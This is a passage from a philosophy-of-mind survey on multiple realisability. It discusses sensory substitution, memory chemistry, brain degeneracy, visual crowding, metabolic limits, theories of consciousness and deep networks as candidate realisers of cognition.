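Maimon and Hemmo favour Flat Physicalism, a theory that Hemmo developed with Orly Shenker and that takes temperature as its model. Countless arrangements of the molecules in a gas have the same average kinetic energy, and the temperature of the gas is that average. On this theory, all the brain states that realise a given mental state likewise share a large-scale physical property, and the mental state is that property. Physicists can identify the shared property of a gas and calculate it. Because some of the original connections remain in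 recovering brains, Maimon and Hemmo infer that these brains have such a property too, but they leave its discovery to neuroscientists.

### Reading by touch

In other cases, one sense seems to take over from another. When blind people read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, whereas the same kind of task reduces its activity in sighted people. Sighted people who wore blindfolds for several days began to show the same activation, which stopped almost as soon as they took the blindfolds off. New connections could not have grown that quickly, so touch must already have had a route to visual cortex.

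Maimon and Hemmo present a dilemma about such cases. If reading Braille gives blind people an experience of the same kind as vision, they share both a mental state and an active brain area with sighted people. If it does not, the mental states differ, and nothing is multiply realised. They add that different experiences with the same brain activity would violate supervenience, which requires every mental difference to come with a physical one. But a scan can show that an area is active in two people without showing that the activity is the same, because even a small patch of cortex contains millions of neurons, which can fire in a vast number of patterns.

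The dilemma also leaves out what seems the most natural comparison, between touch in blind and sighted people. If a blind person and a sighted person can both tell Braille letters apart by touch, they share an ability, but visual cortex is active only in the blind person. This could well be multiple realisation. To establish it, researchers would need to show that the two people perform equally well and that visual cortex helps the blind person do the task.

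Maimon and Hemmo's interpretation is more persuasive for the vOICe, a device that turns camera images into sounds. Some trained users who have been blind from an early age can recognise shapes well enough to score above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. Their visual cortex becomes active as they listen, so their perception may differ from ordinary sight mainly in how the information reaches the brain.

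### The chemistry of memory

Human and bee memory depend on very different brain structures, but the chemistry inside the cells may be much the same. John Bickle argued in 2003 that philosophers find multiple realisation in the brain because they look only at whole systems. His main example was memory consolidation, which turns short-term memories into stable long-term ones.

Consolidation involves a chain of signals inside neurons. A small molecule called cAMP activates an enzyme, PKA, which acts on CREB, a protein that switches genes on. Researchers have found this chain in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. By altering a single protein in the chain, they have bred animals that learn normally and remember for a short time but form no long-term memories.

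Bickle expected other mental abilities to follow the same pattern, for two reasons. First, evolution changes the working parts of proteins more slowly than their less important parts, and it is especially slow to change proteins that perform basic tasks in many types of cell. Second, any mental state that affects behaviour must work through this cellular machinery. Species that inherited the machinery from a common ancestor should therefore share the realisers of such states.

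Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in the chain and the DNA sequences that code for them differ between species. If so, consolidation is multiply realised at the level of amino acids, even if biologists are right to call the proteins by the same names. This resembles the dispute over the pigments in colour vision. Polger and Shapiro would presumably ask whether the differences in sequence affect how the proteins do their job. If the differences have no such effect, Aizawa's reply will persuade only people who already accept the dimensioned view.

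A more serious difficulty for Bickle is that the experiments show only that the chain is *necessary* for consolidation in these animals, while a realiser has to be sufficient. Networks A and B could each contain the same make of threshold unit, and both would stop working without it, but they would still compute exclusive-or in different ways. Bickle's own second reason makes the problem worse. If proteins of this type do the same job in many tissues, most of which store no memories, then their activity cannot be enough for memory. The rest of the realiser must include the neurons and connections that the proteins alter, and these differ greatly between a fly and a mouse.

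### Different brain areas for the same task

Many neuroscientists use brain scans to find the area responsible for each mental ability. In *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, Figdor (2010) argues that the results often point to degeneracy, as the simulations of the pyloric circuit did.

Figdor's main evidence comes from Cathy Price and Karl Friston. In 2002, they examined scans of twelve healthy people doing tasks that involved the meanings of words, such as matching words to pictures. Some areas active in individuals did not appear in the average image or in the image of areas common to everyone. Price and Friston then looked at patients with brain damage who could do such tasks at normal levels. The damage was in areas active in the healthy people, and the patients' scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of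 the areas active in the healthy group was necessary for the tasks.

This is better evidence than partial recovery from aphasia, because the patients performed normally. It suggests that at least two sets of areas are each sufficient for the task. Figdor measures degeneracy by the smallest number of areas that must be damaged for a person to lose the ability. Suppose that areas 1 and 2 together can support a task, and so can areas 1 and 3. Damage to area 1 alone disables both pairs, so the measure is 1. If the second pair were areas 3 and 4, a person would lose the ability only after damage to an area in each pair, so the measure would be 2.

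Figdor does not count every case of degeneracy as multiple realisation. A person's two kidneys, for instance, do the same job in the same way. Reading a word by sounding it out and reading it by recognising it whole may be two different abilities. A cautious researcher would therefore count only cases in which different structures support the same strategy.

Scans are not very good at showing whether a case meets this standard. They detect changes in blood flow or oxygen every few seconds or minutes, over regions that contain millions of neurons. An area may also be active because the brain is inhibiting it, or because a task demands more attention. Price and Friston therefore have quite strong evidence of where the realisers are, but little evidence of how they work.

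"Normal" performance may also hide differences. Figdor mentions people who seemed psychologically normal until scans showed that they had no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that usually connects the two halves of the brain. More detailed testing then found subtle abnormalities. A critic could reasonably ask for similar tests of Price and Friston's patients.

### Visual crowding

Strappini, Martelli and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, try to avoid this problem by choosing an ability that they can define with a number. When other letters surround a letter at the edge of our vision, we can see that something is there but often cannot say which letter it is. This is called crowding. The smallest distance between the letters at which we can recognise it again is the *critical spacing*, measured in degrees of visual angle between the centres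 of neighbouring letters.

At the centre of normal vision, the critical spacing is only about 0.07 degrees. Strappini and colleagues compared several groups of people who need more:

| People | Condition | Position of the letter | Critical spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stroke patients | damage to visual areas at the back of the brain | centre | 0.175° on average |
| Two patients with posterior cortical atrophy | gradual loss of neurons at the back of the brain | centre | 1° and 1.8° |
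| Six people with amblyopia | a squint in early life, after which the brain favoured the other eye | centre | 1.21° on average |
| One man with restored sight | 51 years of blindness | centre | 2.5° |
| Three students | none | 4° from the centre | 1.28° on average |

Strappini and colleagues argue that the four groups of patients share a psychological property, recognising a letter at the centre of vision only when the spacing exceeds 0.07 degrees, and that their brains differ too much for the property to have a single realiser. They then extend the argument to the students, whose brains are healthy. The centre and edge of vision project to different parts of visual cortex, so the students must have used different neurons from the patients.

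The property is less precise than the numbers make it seem. The man with restored sight needed about fourteen times as much space as the stroke patients, so "more than 0.07 degrees" covers a wide range. The groups also took different tests, with a standard of 70 per cent correct for the stroke patients and 50 per cent for the people with amblyopia. Bechtel and Mundale warned about this mismatch of grain.

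The comparison with healthy people can avoid this objection, because critical spacing grows in proportion to distance from the centre of vision. The students needed a spacing of 1.28 degrees at 4 degrees from the centre, or 0.32 degrees per degree of distance. At about 8 degrees, they should need roughly 2.5 degrees, like the man with restored sight. Researchers can match the spacing as closely as they like by choosing the right distance.

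It is harder to show that the realisers differ in kind. A stroke, atrophy and long blindness are different *causes* of crowding, as different mutations are different causes of retinitis pigmentosa. Strappini and colleagues raise the possibility that all three leave the patient with too few neurons for combining the features of a letter, in which case the patients' crowding would have a common realiser. Nobody had investigated the brains of the people with amblyopia in the study that Strappini and colleagues drew on, or that of the man with restored sight. Although the students used different neurons, Strappini and colleagues say that the same computation takes place across the whole visual field. Polger and Shapiro could therefore treat the centre and edge of vision like two copies of network A.

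### Metabolism as a limit on realisers

All these cases concern particular abilities. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) considers the mind as a whole and argues that very few things other than a brain could do everything a brain does.

Philosophers have often imagined replacing the cells of a brain one by one with computer chips. In a version that Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1980, each chip preserves the inputs and outputs of the cell it replaces, and the person goes on speaking as before. This seems plausible if a neuron only receives and sends electrical pulses, but Cao points out that neurons do much more:

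- They respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue rather than along particular connections.
- They use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal to one another.
- They exchange signals with astrocytes, star-shaped cells that help to regulate synapses.
- They change their own structure, and so how they will respond in future.

A replacement would have to do all these things at the right speed. Changing even one chemical could cause trouble. ATP breaks down into adenosine, which also affects neurons. Neurons have receptors for a similar substance, guanosine, but its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's, so one could not simply replace the other. A computer might simulate the chemistry, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao therefore doubts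 that a whole brain's chemistry could be simulated fast enough in the actual world.

Thagard (2022), in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mindbody functionalism*, also argues from the brain's physical needs, by comparing the energy that different computing platforms use.

Cao still counts as a functionalist. On this view, a system has a mind because of what it does, but the task is so demanding that only something very like a brain can do it. Cao limits this claim to the full range of mental states in ordinary life, and is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about multiple realisation of narrow abilities under controlled conditions.

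The argument depends on which of a neuron's activities belong to its mental function. A replacement for network A could compute exclusive-or without matching its power consumption. Similarly, a chip with its own power supply would not need to regulate blood flow to get energy. It would need to imitate the neuron's effects on blood flow only if these made a difference to what the person thinks or does. Cao argues that energy and information are so closely linked in the brain that we cannot separate a neuron's effects on energy supply from its effects on information processing. This is plausible for ATP, which both supplies energy and carries signals, but it needs to be shown case by case.

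Even if minds require living cells, they may still have many realisers. In a review that Cao quotes, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta observes that living systems keep functioning while their parts constantly change, so the material can be crucial even though the functions are multiply realised. Chirimuuta also writes that if cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells, engineers who want to build hardware that performs like a brain will eventually have to turn to synthetic biology.

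### Stating the limits formally

In *What the Func?*, Guest, Blokpoel and Van Rooij (2026) argue that multiple realisability need not be vague. They formalise several things cognitive scientists might mean by "function" and use these to define multiple realisability, which clarifies how it relates to other constraints, such as metabolic ones. They also deny that it concerns only *what* a system computes.

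A function can be multiply realisable even among systems that all meet the same physical limit. Let R be the set of systems that perform the function, and K the set of systems that meet the limit. The function is multiply realisable within the limit if R ∩ K, the set of systems that do both, contains at least two systems that differ in a relevant way.

Suppose again that each unit in networks A and B draws one milliamp while it fires. For the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, one hidden unit and the output unit fire in both networks. When both inputs are on, A's two hidden units fire, while none of B's units do. If all four pairs of inputs are equally common, the average currents are

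A: (0 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 milliamps

B: (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1 milliamp

With a limit of 2 milliamps on the average current, both networks qualify. With a limit of 1.2, only B does, and with a limit of 0.5, neither does. A physical limit can therefore leave many realisers, one or none, and we can't tell which just from knowing that there is a limit. Cao in effect claims that R ∩ K is very small when R is the set of systems that do everything a human brain does. It could still be large when R is the set of systems that recognise faces.

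The result also depends on how one describes the function. In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski distinguishes at least five ways of understanding the function of a physical computing system, each with its own standard for multiple realisation. He concludes that multiple realisability depends heavily on our interests and does little to defend the view that minds are computational. Defenders of that view would do better to argue directly that computation does not depend on a particular material.

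### Consciousness

Disagreements about realisation matter in practice when people ask which systems are conscious. Functionalists think that any system with the right organisation could be conscious, but their view doesn't settle which systems can have that organisation. Cao points out that David Chalmers could be right that two systems with the same organisation always have the same experiences, even if only a brain could have the organisation that ours has.

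According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. A network in which signals only travel forwards, like A or B, has no integrated information, however complicated its outputs, whereas a network with feedback loops could give the same outputs and have some. An ordinary computer that simulates a brain would do the right calculations, but its circuits would not affect one another as neurons do, so on this theory the simulation would not make it conscious. But a system of electronic parts with the right causal structure could be conscious, so the theory allows consciousness to be multiply realised in different materials but not in different causal structures.

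Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, propose a way to compare these theories. They distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system:

1. its behaviour
2. its computations
3. its intrinsic causal structure
4. its organisation as an organism
5. its relations with its environment

Chandaria and colleagues classify each theory of consciousness by the level it treats as critical. For many functionalists this is the second level, and for integrated information theory it is the third. Some theories also require a certain material, such as living tissue. They treat this requirement as a constraint on what can realise the organisation at the other levels, rather than giving these theories a level of their own.

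A requirement for living tissue would exclude silicon computers, but humans, octopuses and bees would all meet it, despite having very different brains. So the claim that only living things can be conscious narrows the class of realisers without reducing it to one. The identity theory that Putnam attacked needs a single physical kind, and showing that there is one takes a further argument.

Chandaria and colleagues apply their scheme to artificial systems with a statistical model that combines someone's confidence in each level with how well a system meets the criteria at that level. For current large language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that these figures are not estimates of the true probability, but the range shows how two people could agree about what a language model can do and still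 disagree almost completely about whether it is conscious, because they disagree about which level matters.

### Neural networks and the study of the mind

Artificial neural networks may also provide evidence about abilities that do not require consciousness. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) describes deep networks, which have many layers of units, as the most plausible man-made realisations so far of sophisticated cognitive functions. It mainly argues that even if networks share some of our mental abilities, multiple realisation would not make psychology independent of neuroscience.

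McGrath and Russin distinguish two sorts of autonomy. Psychology has *ontological* autonomy if its kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. It has *methodological* autonomy if psychologists can and should study the mind without studying brains. McGrath and Russin think that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy.

Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer, so a pawn doesn't have to be a certain shape. But suppose someone is trying to work out the rules by watching a game. On an ordinary board, the eight pieces in the front row look alike, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. The clue is useful even though the players could have used coconuts of assorted sizes. Psychologists don't know the rules of the mind in advance either, so facts about brains can help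 them even if other things could have minds too.

McGrath and Russin use this point against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might at best be "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes that psychologists already study. If a language model produced grammatical sentences because it had learned to represent their structure, linguists would have no reason to abandon the idea of grammatical structure, but they could still study the model to find out which structures it uses and whether it can acquire them from examples alone.

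Bechtel and Mundale made a similar assumption but argued for the opposite conclusion. They took the fact that psychologists find neuroscience useful as evidence against multiple realisation. This argument also fails if the observer of the chess game can learn from the shapes of the pieces. Figdor had already objected in 2010 that scientists can look for several structures behind one ability and still use everything they know about the brain.

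A network and a brain that share an ability may not be different realisers of it. McGrath and Russin cite studies in which deep networks predicted the responses of human brains to images and language. They also cite evidence that language models represent the grammatical structure of sentences, and that these representations affect what the models write. Such similarities are a reason to think that the network and the brain have the same ability, but they may also mean that the two work in much the same way. Cao makes the related point that networks that perform well on some tasks show how strongly a task can limit the designs that will work.

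The network and the brain would still differ in material, as copies of network A made from transistors and from relays do. This difference may be enough for Putnam's argument that the ability is not identical to a kind of brain state. To show that the network and the brain also work differently, researchers would need to find differences in their computations, for example by disabling parts of the network and comparing its errors with those of people with brain damage.
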